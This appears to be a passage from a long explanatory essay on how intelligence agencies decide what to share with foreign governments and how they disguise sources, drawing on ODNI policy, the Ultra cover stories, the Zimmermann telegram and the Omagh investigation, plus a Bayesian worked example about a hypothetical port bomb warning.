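Refusals and appeals work much as they do for tearlines. The originator must explain a refusal in writing and consider any different wording the embassy proposes, such as "a freight gate" for "the east freight gate". If the agencies still disagree, the Director of National Intelligence has the final say. A holder who thinks a marking is wrong can use a separate procedure.

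Classified military information, protected nuclear data and intelligence from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act fall outside this process and have their own rules. The act covers collection on territory under US control. If the agency had heard the call through such surveillance, the embassy would need to know that the act or its special court allowed the release before the other tests mattered.

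### What the criteria keep back

Policy Guidance 403.1 sets two tiers of restrictions on release. Officials may not release intelligence at all if doing so would break US law or a treaty, if it contains certain information about Americans or from grand juries, or if it came from a partner government that has not consented. In a second group of cases, release is "generally not authorized", meaning the Director of National Intelligence must approve any exception after hearing the originator's views, and may refer it to the National Security Council.

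Intelligence about the recipient's own country is in the second group. This makes warnings difficult to release, because a government mostly needs to be warned about things on its own soil, but such a report also reveals that the United States has been watching there. The interior ministry may be grateful to hear about the van, and then wonder how the Americans learned what two men in its own city were planning.

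ODNI makes exceptions for intelligence that the two countries produced together, for intelligence that the United States obtained at the recipient's request or with its help or consent, and for releases with "a clear and overriding benefit to the U.S." The wording does not make clear whether an official who finds such a benefit still needs the director's approval. Under the exception for requests, a government that has asked the United States in advance to watch for threats to its ports should be easier to warn than one that has never raised the subject, at least if the agency was acting on that request when it heard the call.

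The second group also includes information that reveals specific collection "either directly or by inference" and so endangers its future. The words "by inference" make the rule much wider. It could cover the east gate even in a version of the port report that leaves out the phone call. To apply the rule, a disclosure officer has to guess what the readers already know and how hard they will think about the report, and the guidance gives no method for doing this. An officer who can't tell what the ministry might work out will find it easier to refuse than to defend a guess.

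The ban on passing on a partner's intelligence is stricter, and ODNI gives the director no power to waive it. It also covers intelligence from joint operations. If a British service had the access to the mobile network and had passed the call to the Americans, Washington could not warn the port's government without London's consent, even if every other test were met. As with ORCON at home, only the originator, in this case the British service, can judge what a release might expose. The United States asks the same of others, since the protection test requires confidence that a recipient will not pass US intelligence to a third government.

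Byman's examples of breaches include President Trump's 2017 disclosure of Israeli information relating to Syria, which angered Israel, and several large leaks of allied material. He writes that in almost all these cases the damage was short-lived and cooperation resumed. Allies probably resumed cooperation more because they need American intelligence than because they didn't mind the breaches. They might take longer to forgive a small service that gave away a partner's source.

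Officials must also refer a release to the National Security Council if it would support lethal action. In the port case, the embassy could follow the ordinary rules if it expected the local police to arrest the driver, but it would have to refer the release if it expected the army to kill him.

### When the van is hours away

ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*, or Policy Guidance 403.3, allows emergency exceptions to most of these restrictions. It is the foreign counterpart of the rule that would let an officer telephone the gatehouse. An agency head or designee may authorize release to otherwise ineligible foreign recipients, whatever the report's markings, if officials need either to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the United States, and the normal procedure would probably take too long.

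The procedure applies only if officials expect the event within the next 24 hours. On 5 May the van is four days away, so the embassy can't use the procedure until the early hours of 8 May. A warning is therefore hardest to release when the event is several days away, which is too far off for an emergency and too soon for a routine answer. A port could also reroute freight or bring in more guards most cheaply during those days. An official determined to get the warning out might be tempted to wait until the procedure applies.

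The originator's control is much weaker in an emergency. Officials should make every attempt to consult the originator, ODNI, the CIA and the State Department beforehand, but they can release the intelligence without doing so if there is no time. They must report the release to the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days afterward. The report must describe what they disclosed, to whom and how, and why they thought the threat was imminent.

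They must also limit the release to "the absolute minimum" and to people who need it to deal with the threat, sanitize the intelligence as far as practical, and use a tearline if there is one. The intelligence goes through government channels, and the recipient should promise, in writing where practicable, not to pass it on. Sanitizing in a hurry is risky, particularly for someone at another agency, so a tearline written on 4 May would be much safer than one improvised at 3 a.m. on the 9th.

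ODNI leaves two points open that could matter a great deal. First, officials may override any dissemination controls on the report, but ODNI doesn't mention a partner's refusal, so releasing a British intercept might still require British consent. Second, the examples of emergencies include danger to American, allied and coalition civilians and to the infrastructure of friendly countries, but not danger to a rival's civilians. The general definition, a threat to life, is broad enough to include them, and the examples aren't exhaustive, but an official who wanted to refuse could cite the omission.

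### NOFORN as a habit

Allied officials complain that American analysts use NOFORN whenever they haven't had time to think about it. Byman drew on more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts in the United States and allied countries, and concluded that the system often defaults to NOFORN even when no highly sensitive source is involved. "It's NOFORN, and it has always been that way," an allied official told him. Another had seen the label on unclassified information.

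Corbett and Danoy (2022) had reached the same view in *Beyond NOFORN*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Sean Corbett is a former senior British intelligence officer who spent two years in the US system trying to improve sharing, and James Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe. They argue that the relevant policies are so numerous and ambiguous that only an expert could reconcile them, and that a busy analyst therefore picks the marking that can't get anyone into trouble.

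They describe how an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose reports depend heavily on other agencies' material, had to check with the originator before discussing a CIA or NSA report with a Five Eyes colleague. The analyst had to ask whether the partner already had the report, and even when the answer was yes, confirmation often took weeks. The report's tracking number changed at each stage, which probably added to the delay. Many of the Pentagon's disclosure officers were analysts who did the job on top of another one, with minimal training.

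Incentives also favor refusal. Byman found that agencies punish improper sharing, sometimes by penalizing individual junior officials, and offer few rewards for sharing well. He reports that some of the reforms after September 2001 made sharing with foreign governments harder. Officials brought agencies together in joint centers so that they would share with one another. One agency could once have let a cleared foreign officer into the room, but now all of them had a say, and the strictest agency's view tended to prevail.

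The written rules are less to blame than the complaint suggests. ODNI tells agencies to keep restrictive markings to the minimum necessary, and the default for plain, recent, unmarked intelligence is RELIDO. NOFORN is the written default only for older material, material with other controls, and partners' unmarked information. Those categories cover a lot, though, and Corbett and Danoy found that the Defense Department, which has nine of the 18 intelligence agencies, had not adopted RELIDO.

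The evidence for the habit is good, but nobody has measured how widespread it is. Byman acknowledges that his interviews were anonymous and concentrated on problems, and most of his interviewees also valued what the United States shared. Neither work contains a count of NOFORN reports or an estimate of how many could safely have been shared. Byman concedes that the harm from withholding is nearly impossible to measure, because nobody can observe what an ally would have done with a report it never saw.

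Corbett and Danoy would reverse the default by making finished intelligence releasable to the Five Eyes unless somebody justifies marking it NOFORN. They would let Five Eyes officers who work inside US agencies read NOFORN material by giving them the privileges and obligations of dual citizens during the posting. They also want allies to agree in advance on what to collect, so that reports start out releasable. A central office under the Director of National Intelligence would review material for release. The Atlantic Council's *A ten-step guide to transforming intelligence sharing with US allies* (2022), which summarizes their plan, suggests making a Five Eyes training program a condition of promotion.

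Under Byman's most radical proposal, a NOFORN document without significant extra codewords would be released automatically if its originator missed the deadline for a decision. An overworked office could then no longer refuse a request just by leaving it in the queue, but it might start sending standard refusals just before the deadline. The proposal would work better if refusing took more effort than approving, so someone would have to read the written reasons for refusals and reject the perfunctory ones.

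According to Corbett and Danoy, Australia already makes every finished report from its Defence Intelligence Organisation releasable to the Five Eyes unless a very senior official accepts a strong case for restricting it. All their interviewees considered this the best practice. Britain and Canada have their own labels, such as UK Eyes Only and Canadian Eyes Only, which restrict sharing in roughly the same way as NOFORN. Britain also deliberately keeps its defense intelligence systems separate from those of its intelligence agencies, which limits how much source material its officers can pass on.

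The officials who refuse requests have a case too, and Byman puts much of it himself. Al-Qaeda had little chance of placing an agent inside an allied service, whereas China and Russia are good at it and keep trying. Russia has penetrated Poland's services many times since the Cold War. A foreign official told Byman that his or her service would hesitate to share with the Philippines because of Chinese penetration. In a larger group, as the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims has argued, the least trusted member largely determines how good the exchange is. A mistake can cost a source's life or the value of a satellite system worth billions. (Allies can say much the same about Washington, where Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow and Edward Snowden gave them to journalists.)

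Byman accepts that more sharing will lead to more compromises, but thinks that sharing too little probably does more harm. He may well be right about finished assessments, which usually draw on many sources, so a reader can seldom trace a sentence to one of them once the references are removed. The argument is weaker for a report like the one about the port, which rests on a single call. Corbett and Danoy want NOFORN to be rare on single-source reports too, but the cautious officials seem to be right about those, at least until someone has checked what the facts reveal about the source. None of the proposals would do much for a government that isn't a trusted ally.

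### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

The rules describe how an official should judge a single request. Political leaders can also reduce the intelligence shared with a whole country, and did so more than once in these two years.

In March 2025 the United States abruptly paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. A contributor to ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, visited Kyiv that month and heard officials' worries about the pause. The contributor also noticed an increase in Russian attacks, though one visitor's impression can't show that the pause caused it. In June, ODNI officials assured NATO counterparts in Brussels that their partnerships would continue.

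South Korea's case is closer to the ordinary rules, because it began with a suspected breach of confidence. In March 2026 the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026) describes the site as unconfirmed. US officials believed Chung had used intelligence they had shared, and in April they began withholding some of their reporting on North Korea. Chung said his information came from public sources.

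The cut was partial. In October South Korea's National Intelligence Service denied a report that it was receiving only missile intelligence, according to Yonhap's *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026). The service said cooperation also continued on North Korea's conventional forces, cybersecurity and other subjects. Even a partial cut matters because South Korea depends so heavily on American intelligence. Byman cites a 2016 estimate that 85% of its intercepts and imagery of the North came from the United States.

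Experts expected the dispute to last because Washington distrusted some officials in Seoul, according to *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (Park, 2026). Two months later, on 7 December, a presidential official told reporters that most of the limits on intelligence sharing were gone (*US intelligence sharing with South Korea nearly back to normal*, IANS, 2026). President Lee had by then nominated replacements for Chung and the intelligence chief, but the official denied that this was why the limits had been eased.

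If Chung was telling the truth, his country lost intelligence for about eight months because he named a place anyone could have found. A recipient can't easily prove where a fact came from, and US officials would struggle to explain their suspicion without confirming what they had shared. The protest must have suggested to North Korea that the Americans had intelligence on Kusong.

Allies have also been holding back. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes isolated decisions by allies to limit what they share with the United States, whose president openly uses intelligence support as leverage. It considers a complete break very unlikely, because none of the services could manage without the others. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warned in March 2026 that unpredictable American behavior could weaken partners'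 commitment. A partner that shares less also gives permission less often for its intelligence to be passed on, so Washington must withhold more of what it knows from other governments.

The restrictions inside the US government are unrelated to NOFORN or Directive 403, since all the readers are American. Citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the subject, Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group within ODNI that combines the views of all 18 agencies. Lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused the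 lawmakers of leaking.

The agencies dispute some of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical level. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed the election-threat briefings that Gabbard's office had stopped giving Congress.

Problems within a government can still reduce what it shares abroad. Byman observes that countries whose agencies don't share with one another, including the United States, also find it harder to share with foreigners. The council's assessments combine many agencies' reporting into finished products, the kind reformers most want released by default. Five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that none of the council's recent assessments had focused on the war in Iran, so there would be no joint assessment of the war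 to release.

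## How do services disguise where a fact came from?

An originator who agrees to share a report may still worry that its wording, precision or timing will reveal the source. Removing the sourcing details leaves these clues in place, so services also reword the remaining text, make it less precise, mix it with other material, delay it, or offer another explanation of how they know. Rewording usually does the reader little harm, but a false explanation can do a lot, because it gives the reader the wrong reasons for believing or doubting the report.

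### Paraphrase

For much of the twentieth century, governments required paraphrasing to protect their own codes. If an enemy records a coded telegram and later finds its exact text in a newspaper or a captured file, he can compare the two letter by letter and see what each letter turned into. If a cipher machine produced the telegram, he can look for the settings that would have encoded the text that way. If he finds them, he can read every other message that used the same settings, perhaps a whole day's traffic. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack. Rewording the text makes the attack much harder because the letters no longer line up.

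Muffett's *1947* reproduces the warning on a British telegram from that year. The warning required anyone passing the text outside the British or Allied government services to paraphrase it first. It exempted messages sent by one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An enemy who works out the key to one such message learns nothing about the others.

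The US War Department's *Operating Instructions for Combined Cipher Machines* (1945) covered machines that let American and British forces read each other's messages. Under changes issued in February 1946, code clerks had to cut any message of 50 letters or more at a random point and swap the two pieces. They padded shorter messages with unrelated words, such as "fly salt" at the start and "disk jail cue" at the end. Even an enemy who had the exact text would then have trouble telling where it began in the coded version. Staff could generally circulate word-for-word copies of these messages, but they had to paraphrase a message if a clerk had forgotten to cut or pad it, or if it was also being sent in a weaker cipher.

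For advice on how to reword a message, clerks could turn to the US Army's *Basic Cryptography* (1950), which replaced manuals from 1944 and 1945, according to Feedbagel's *Historical US Military Doctrine*. They were to change the order of the sentences, move the subject, verb and clauses around within each sentence, and use synonyms wherever possible. Cutting words was better than adding them, because an expert could strip the padding from an expanded version and recover something close to the original. Here is the port warning before and after such treatment:

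> Before: The van will enter Port Averill by the east freight gate before dawn on 9 May. The van carries explosives. The driver will be alone.
>
> After: A lone driver is to take a van of explosives into Port Averill early on 9 May, through the freight entrance on its east side.

The new version would be hard to match to the original, but it changes "before dawn" to "early", which a guard might take to mean eight o'clock. Whoever rewrites a warning has to know which words its readers will rely on, and a code clerk may not know this.

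Designers of modern ciphers assume an enemy will have plenty of matching plain and enciphered text, so the original reason for paraphrasing has largely gone. But services still have to disguise their targets' words. Suppose the organizer told the driver to "come in by the baker's door", his private name for the east gate. If the warning quotes that phrase and the organizer sees it, he will know somebody heard the call, so the agency would write "the driver will use the east freight gate".

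That sentence is safer and easier to use, but it hides that an analyst had to guess what "the baker's door" meant. Such guesses are common. Gibson (2009), in *Review of Intercepted Intelligence in Relation to the Omagh Bombing*, found that dissident republicans in Northern Ireland normally used guarded language and code words on the telephone. Listeners could never be completely certain who was speaking or what they were discussing, and the real subject was often smuggling. A paraphrase should therefore keep the doubt, for example by saying that the driver will "probably" use the east gate.

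Paraphrase may protect a source less well than some people have expected. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but very few officials saw the results. A congressional committee later concluded that secrecy about the broken codes had come to matter more than the information in the messages, and that sufficient paraphrase could have protected the source. USCIB, the board that oversaw American communications intelligence (COMINT) after the war, reproduces these criticisms in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*. The committee was right that too few people had the information, but it was probably too hopeful about paraphrase, because a Japanese officer who saw even a perfect paraphrase could still have asked how the Americans knew its contents.

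### Blurring details and mixing sources

Making times and places less precise helps with that problem. "The van will reach the east freight gate at 4:15 a.m. on 9 May" might become "attackers may try to enter the port by a freight gate on the morning of 9 May". More people could have known the second version, though the port again needs extra guards and longer hours.

Allied commanders in the Second World War applied the same idea to orders based on Ultra, their name for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. These orders could never give the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured them. The officers who carried them out presumably had less detail than their commanders.

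A writer can also describe the source more vaguely. For example, "we heard a call between the organizer and the driver" can become "a source in a position to know reports". The new wording is true, and it could describe a microphone, a cousin or the driver himself. This works only if the agency doesn't reserve the phrase for technical sources, as US agencies do with "sensitive source".

Mixing sources hides one fact among several. Suppose the police also know that a member of the group hired a van on 2 May and that another has photographed the port's gates. The agency could replace "the organizer told the driver to use the east gate" with this:

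> A group that has hired a van and photographed the port's gates will probably try to bring explosives through the east freight gate before dawn on 9 May.

A reader can't tell which of these facts led to the judgment about the east gate. The sentence is honest as long as the hire and the photographs are real, though it may make that judgment look better supported than it is.

Wartime weather forecasting shows how mixing sources can hide one of them. Late in the war, Allied codebreakers gave a few cleared forecasters weather information from enemy messages, including readings from Japanese weather stations. The forecasters drew maps that gave no hint of the source, and local weather officers added their own observations. Aircrews received only the forecast and did not need to know where the readings came from.

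Readers who want to check the reasoning are worse off. French troops in the US Sixth Army Group in 1944 and 1945 weren't cleared for Ultra, but they received the group's general estimates, which drew on it. According to an American officer's report that USCIB reproduces, these estimates put the German forces facing the French at about a quarter of the French army's size. The French thought the Germans had four times as many men as they did, and protested indignantly for about six months before they began to trust the American figures. Because the Americans couldn't show them the better information behind the estimates, the French lost much of its value during that time.

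### Waiting for a second copy

Delaying a warning gives a service time to find another way to learn the same fact. On 3 May the agency could write, "The group plans to attack the east freight gate on 9 May." If it waits until the driver hires a van on 6 May, it can write on 7 May, "A man who hired a van yesterday may be planning to attack the port." The driver will probably blame the hire company for the leak, but the port will have two days to prepare instead of six.

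Britain used a delay of this kind in 1917. In January Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent his ambassador in Washington a coded telegram to forward to Mexico City. He proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, and offered help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval codebreakers intercepted the telegram and soon decoded enough of it to see its importance.

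Publishing the telegram would have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their code. It would also have shown the Americans that Britain was reading their cables, because the telegram had crossed the Atlantic on an American diplomatic line that Washington had let the Germans use for peace talks.

The ambassador had forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph in an older code. A British agent obtained a copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. This version had a different date and heading, and Britain's codebreakers could read the older code more fully. British officials gave the text to the American ambassador in London in late February, more than five weeks after the first interception, and American newspapers published it on 1 March. When German officials compared the published text with their files, the details pointed to a leak in the Americas. They questioned their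 legation in Mexico in telegrams that the British also read.

The delay also gave the British a cover source, the Mexican copy. It was an unusually good one because it was real and the Germans could find the evidence for it themselves. The British admitted to the Americans that they had a German codebook and had obtained telegrams in Mexico, but not that they had first read the message on an American line. The five-week wait did Britain little harm, since Zimmermann's offer would take effect only if the United States went to war, but a port with six days' notice of a bomb can't wait that long.

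### Ultra and its cover stories

A service that can't wait for a second source may have to arrange or invent one. For example, a service that heard a plan in a telephone call might say instead that a customs officer had doubts about the van's papers. That account is true but incomplete if the service quietly asked a real officer to look at the papers and she found something wrong, but it is a lie if no such officer exists. The Allies used both kinds of cover for Ultra.

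First, they let few people know the truth. Under rules that took effect in April 1944, Ultra normally went no lower than an army's headquarters, where only the commander and a handful of named senior officers received it. Each had to sign a form accepting the penalties for breaking secrecy, during the war and after it. Commanders could add other staff officers, and some did. Lower units could usually receive the information only as an order that didn't reveal the source.

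Any action also needed another plausible explanation. Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, unless suitable reconnaissance had also taken place. In the Mediterranean, a British aircraft would fly close enough to an enemy supply ship to be seen before the attack, so the ship's crew could report that a plane had found them. Under the rules, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. If cloud kept the reconnaissance plane away, the attackers presumably had to let the ship go.

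The US Navy used a different cover in the Atlantic. It sent its ships estimates of German submarines' positions that supposedly came from direction finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places. The story was easy to believe because the Navy really did use direction finding, and used it well. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had better long-range detection equipment. USCIB also says they never suspected the truth, which overstates the success, because the German navy investigated the security of its ciphers more than once. Each time it decided that they were safe, partly because the cover story gave the investigators something else to blame.

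Many people on the Allied side believed the cover stories too. In *Ultra Memoir*, Lewis Powell, an American air intelligence officer who later became a Supreme Court justice, recalled thinking that some of his information came from Coastal Command, the British force that patrolled the sea by air. He added that he "really did not know". The belief was reasonable, because his information often did come from Coastal Command. It also did him little harm, since photographs and sightings are fairly trustworthy.

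Readers may discard good intelligence if they distrust its cover source. Early in the Second World War, the British disguised their best decrypts as reports from secret agents. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described three kinds of reader. Some knew the secret and used the reports properly. Some guessed it and sometimes used the reports carelessly, because nobody could give security instructions to people who weren't supposed to know. Others believed the story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The British gave up this disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover.

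Winston Churchill used the same disguise in a warning to a government he distrusted. In April 1941 he wrote to Joseph Stalin that a "trusted agent" had reported German tank divisions moving toward southern Poland, a sign that Germany might attack the Soviet Union. The information came from decrypted Enigma messages, so Churchill was asking Stalin to take an unnamed spy's word for something the Germans had written themselves. A franker letter might not have persuaded Stalin either, because he had his own reasons to reject British warnings.

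A false source can also make a reader too confident. If one warning cites a "customs officer" and another "a source in a position to know", the port may believe that two sources reported what came from a single call, as it might with two versions of one report. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023), a British report, calls this circular reporting. Services can prevent it by telling each other where each fact came from, but a cover source is meant to hide that information.

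The Allies still thought it worthwhile to invent sources when necessary. The rules allowed "manufactured" agents' reports, and when a matter was urgent, the American officers with the Sixth Army Group sometimes made up what one of them called an "approximately correct story" for the French. USCIB concluded that the wartime rules were sound and had protected the source while allowing the greatest possible use of it. Its members' agencies had helped run the system it was judging, but Ultra did stay secret throughout the war.

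Secure delivery also slowed messages down. A US Army study of Ultra in Europe, which the NSA later placed in the public archives, found that some officers had to travel to collect messages from a unit shared with another headquarters. They could get only one delivery a day, and the delay may have prevented them from using some of the intelligence. Army headquarters received their messages by one-time pad, while larger headquarters farther back used machines that let the same number of people handle at least three times as many messages. Bad weather also garbled the pad messages more. The rule keeping machines out of army headquarters dated from the North African campaign, when the enemy might have overrun a headquarters and captured one. It stayed in force after that danger had mostly passed, so the units that most needed speed had the slower system.

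### The Coventry legend

The best-known story about what Britain sacrificed to protect Ultra is almost certainly false. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of the center of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham wrote that Churchill had learned the target's name from Ultra that afternoon and chose not to evacuate the city because that might reveal that Britain was reading German messages.

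Wartime records released later don't support this. Decrypts had shown that a large raid, code-named "Moonlight Sonata", was coming, but they hadn't clearly identified Coventry as the target. Churchill set out for the country that afternoon, then turned back because he expected the bombers to attack London. British radio specialists did work out the target a few hours before the raid by tracing the radio beams that guided the German aircraft, but their attempt to jam the beams failed. If Churchill had wanted to warn Coventry in time, he could have attributed the warning to the beams, which were a good cover source.

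The legend has probably lasted because the dilemma in it is real. The Ultra rules did require commanders to give up attacks they couldn't explain by another source. But the choice was usually whether to attack an enemy ship or a supply column, and a reconnaissance flight often provided the explanation they needed.

### Photographs from Cuba

In October 1962 the United States had a source it could reveal publicly. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba, and on 25 October the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed enlarged photographs to the United Nations Security Council. The United States had to lower the photographs' classification to release them, but the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 over its own territory in 1960 and already knew what the plane was for, so the photographs mainly revealed how good the camera was.

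Stevenson did not need to mention Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6. Penkovsky had supplied technical documents on Soviet missiles, including the SS-4, the type at the first sites analysts identified. The documents helped the analysts recognize the missiles and estimate how soon crews could fire them. A full account of one photograph might have read, "We know this is an SS-4 site because it matches a manual from an officer in Moscow." The public version needed only the sentence "This photograph shows a site for medium-range missiles."

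It is debatable how much Penkovsky's material added, since the analysts could also compare the missiles with pictures from Moscow parades. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had already been watching him for months and arrested him on 22 October, three days before Stevenson's presentation, so the photographs didn't expose him.

This cover source was the fairest to its audience of those described here. The photographs were genuine evidence, and other governments could have their own experts examine them. Stevenson left out part of the explanation but gave nobody a false reason to believe him. The method requires evidence that is both convincing and safe to show. The agency in the port case has only one telephone call, so it has no such evidence. It might have some if the police followed the driver and photographed him near the gate with the van.

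### Asking before acting

A recipient can expose the source by acting on a report, however carefully the agency worded it. British agencies therefore use an "action-on" rule, which requires anyone who receives intercepted intelligence to ask the agency that supplied it for permission before acting on it. The port's police could read about the east gate, but they would need permission before searching vans there, and the agency might ask them to search at two other gates as well.

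The rule goes further than an originator's usual control over onward sharing. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament calls this control the "control principle", and it covers even the fact that a partner has shared something. Courts can override it. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of American intelligence in a case about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident, in American custody. This strained intelligence sharing between Britain and the United States.

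The investigation of the Omagh bombing shows how the action-on rule can work. On 15 August 1998 the Real IRA, which opposed the Northern Ireland peace agreement, killed 29 people and two unborn children with a car bomb in the town of Omagh. GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, was supplying intelligence to Special Branch, the intelligence arm of the Northern Ireland police. Gibson, then the commissioner overseeing the intelligence services, found that it had done so promptly, sometimes by telephone almost as soon as its staff had listened to a call. He also found that no intercept could have prevented the bombing.

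Before giving this material to the detectives investigating the murders, Special Branch had to ask GCHQ for permission to use the intelligence in sanitized form and agree with it on the exact words. This rule applied even to sharing with other members of Special Branch. It gave GCHQ a chance to catch a dangerous detail that a police officer might miss, but it also added a step whenever the intelligence was needed urgently.

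The detectives received names but no telephone numbers. According to the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland's *The RUC handling of certain intelligence* (2014), Special Branch had relevant numbers but left them out when it briefed the detectives on 20 August and 9 September. (The RUC was the Northern Ireland police force at the time.) In the early weeks, the detectives had to put substantial resources they could have used elsewhere into analyzing telephone records, and the investigation was delayed.

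Sanitization was only part of the reason the arrests were slow. On 20 August the senior detective received the names of suspects, but was not told their roles in the attack or that they were believed to belong to a group planning a bombing campaign. He decided he had nothing to act on. The Ombudsman thought the detective could have tried to arrest them within days, as the police had done with five other men on less information. The detectives received a fuller account on 9 September, and later that month police on both sides of the border arrested 14 people, all of whom were released.

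Special Branch was careful because its officers believed that passing on more could break the law, and that misusing intercepts might wreck a later trial. The Ombudsman took legal advice and found their view reasonable, though lawyers disagreed about what the law allowed. He recommended clarifying the law so that police could act with confidence after another attack like Omagh.

GCHQ might well have agreed to release at least some of the telephone numbers. Gibson found no record that Special Branch had asked, and no police witness knew of a request that GCHQ had refused.

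## When does a sanitized report still reveal its source?

Rewording a report protects the source only if the facts that remain could have come from somewhere else. The organizer of the port plot named the east gate on only one call, so a warning that mentions the gate points to that call however it is worded. A fact that only one sensor could have picked up also reveals its source. A government that publishes the temperature inside another country's sealed bunker effectively admits that it has an instrument in there, or a person who can read one.

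Probability theory can help officials apply ODNI's restriction on intelligence that reveals its collection "by inference".

### Working backward from a fact

Suppose that police search vans at the east gate and the organizer starts looking for the leak. He trusts the driver completely, but he can think of four other explanations. Somebody may have listened to his phone, or the police may have heard from the explosives dealer, the van hire company or the cousin who lent him a garage. He considers these equally likely, so each starts at 25%.

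He named the gate only on the phone. He thinks that if somebody was listening, there was a 0.8 probability that the police would hear about the gate and act on it. The dealer, the hire company and the cousin could only have guessed, so he puts the probability at 0.05 for each of them.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides by the sum of all these products. For the phone, that gives:

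> (0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.2 ÷ 0.2375 = 84%

The organizer's suspicion of his phone has risen from 25% to 84%, and he will probably throw it away. Now suppose that the warning mentions only "a freight gate" and the guards search at all of them. The phone would supply that fact with a probability of 0.9, and each of the others with 0.6, because anyone who knew about a van and a port could work it out:

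> (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.225 ÷ 0.675 = 33%

The phone is slightly more likely to supply the vague fact than the precise one, yet the vague fact is much safer because the others could easily have supplied it too. The organizer's suspicion of the phone depends on how likely the phone was to supply the fact compared with the others, a ratio of 16 to 1 for the east gate and 1.5 to 1 for a freight gate. An officer checking a draft should therefore spend most of the time working out who else could have known. Paraphrasing doesn't help because it changes neither probability.

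The organizer's initial suspicion also matters. If he had thought there was only a 1% chance that his phone was compromised, the search at the east gate would have raised his suspicion to just 14%. The German investigators who repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure probably started with similarly low suspicion. An agency can't count on this, though, because a group that has already lost one network to eavesdroppers will start well above 25%.

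Leaving the gate out of the warning can even reduce the organizer's suspicion of the phone. He expects a warning based on eavesdropping to mention the east gate four times in five, so if it doesn't, his suspicion falls to about 7%. This works only if he doesn't know that agencies omit such details on purpose, and ODNI has published the list of what they may omit.

The formula is hard to use mainly because the agency doesn't know the organizer's numbers. Most of what it knows about the group comes from the phone, so it may not know whether he also mentioned the gate to his cousin over dinner. If the officers wrongly assume he did, they will name the gate and lose the phone as a source.

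### Adding up small clues

A fact with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is fairly safe to release once. Suppose, however, that the agency issues a string of vague warnings about the group, each containing a new fact with that same ratio. The organizer's suspicion of his phone would be 33% after the first warning, 43% after the second, 63% after the fourth and 85% after the seventh. Seven vague warnings would then have exposed the phone as thoroughly as one precise one. (The clues have to be independent of one another. Seven copies of the same warning count once.)

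Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Just Security quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's definition, in which pieces of information that are of little or no use individually can become more significant when combined. US courts have accepted the point. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* cites the Supreme Court case CIA v. Sims for the idea that something trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene.

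Critics of the mosaic theory mostly object to how officials use it. Since September 2001, the US government has increasingly used it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Just Security. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called it uncontroversial as a fact about the world but observed that it usually serves as an argument. Pozen thought the theory was by nature especially prone to abuse, WNYC Studios reported. An official can say of any document that somebody might combine it with other information, and a judge who hasn't seen that information can hardly disagree.

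Even finding out how an agency uses the theory can be hard. One requester sued for records of the FBI's thinking about the theory and its possible uses in information requests. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit overturned a judgment for the FBI because the Bureau hadn't sufficiently explained how it handled the files.

Small clues do add up, but only if each one is more likely under one explanation than under the others. A fact that every possible source was equally likely to supply has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand such facts reveal nothing about the source. An official who refuses to release a fact on mosaic grounds should be able to tell a reviewer, at least in secret, which source the fact would make more likely and roughly by how much. Officials might be unable to do this for many refusals, though they surely could for some.

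### A different gate for every suspect

Instead of waiting for clues to accumulate, the organizer can set what is sometimes called a canary trap. He can tell the dealer that the van will use the west gate, tell his cousin that it will use the north gate, and mention the south gate on the phone. Then he watches where the guards gather. Because he mentioned each gate to only one person or on the phone, the guards' location points to the likely source.

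A government can run the same trap on a much larger scale by varying several details at once. Ten details with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, enough to give every reader in a large department a different copy. Paraphrasing will remove a planted spelling or unusual turn of phrase, but not a planted date or quantity, because those are the facts the warning is meant to pass on.

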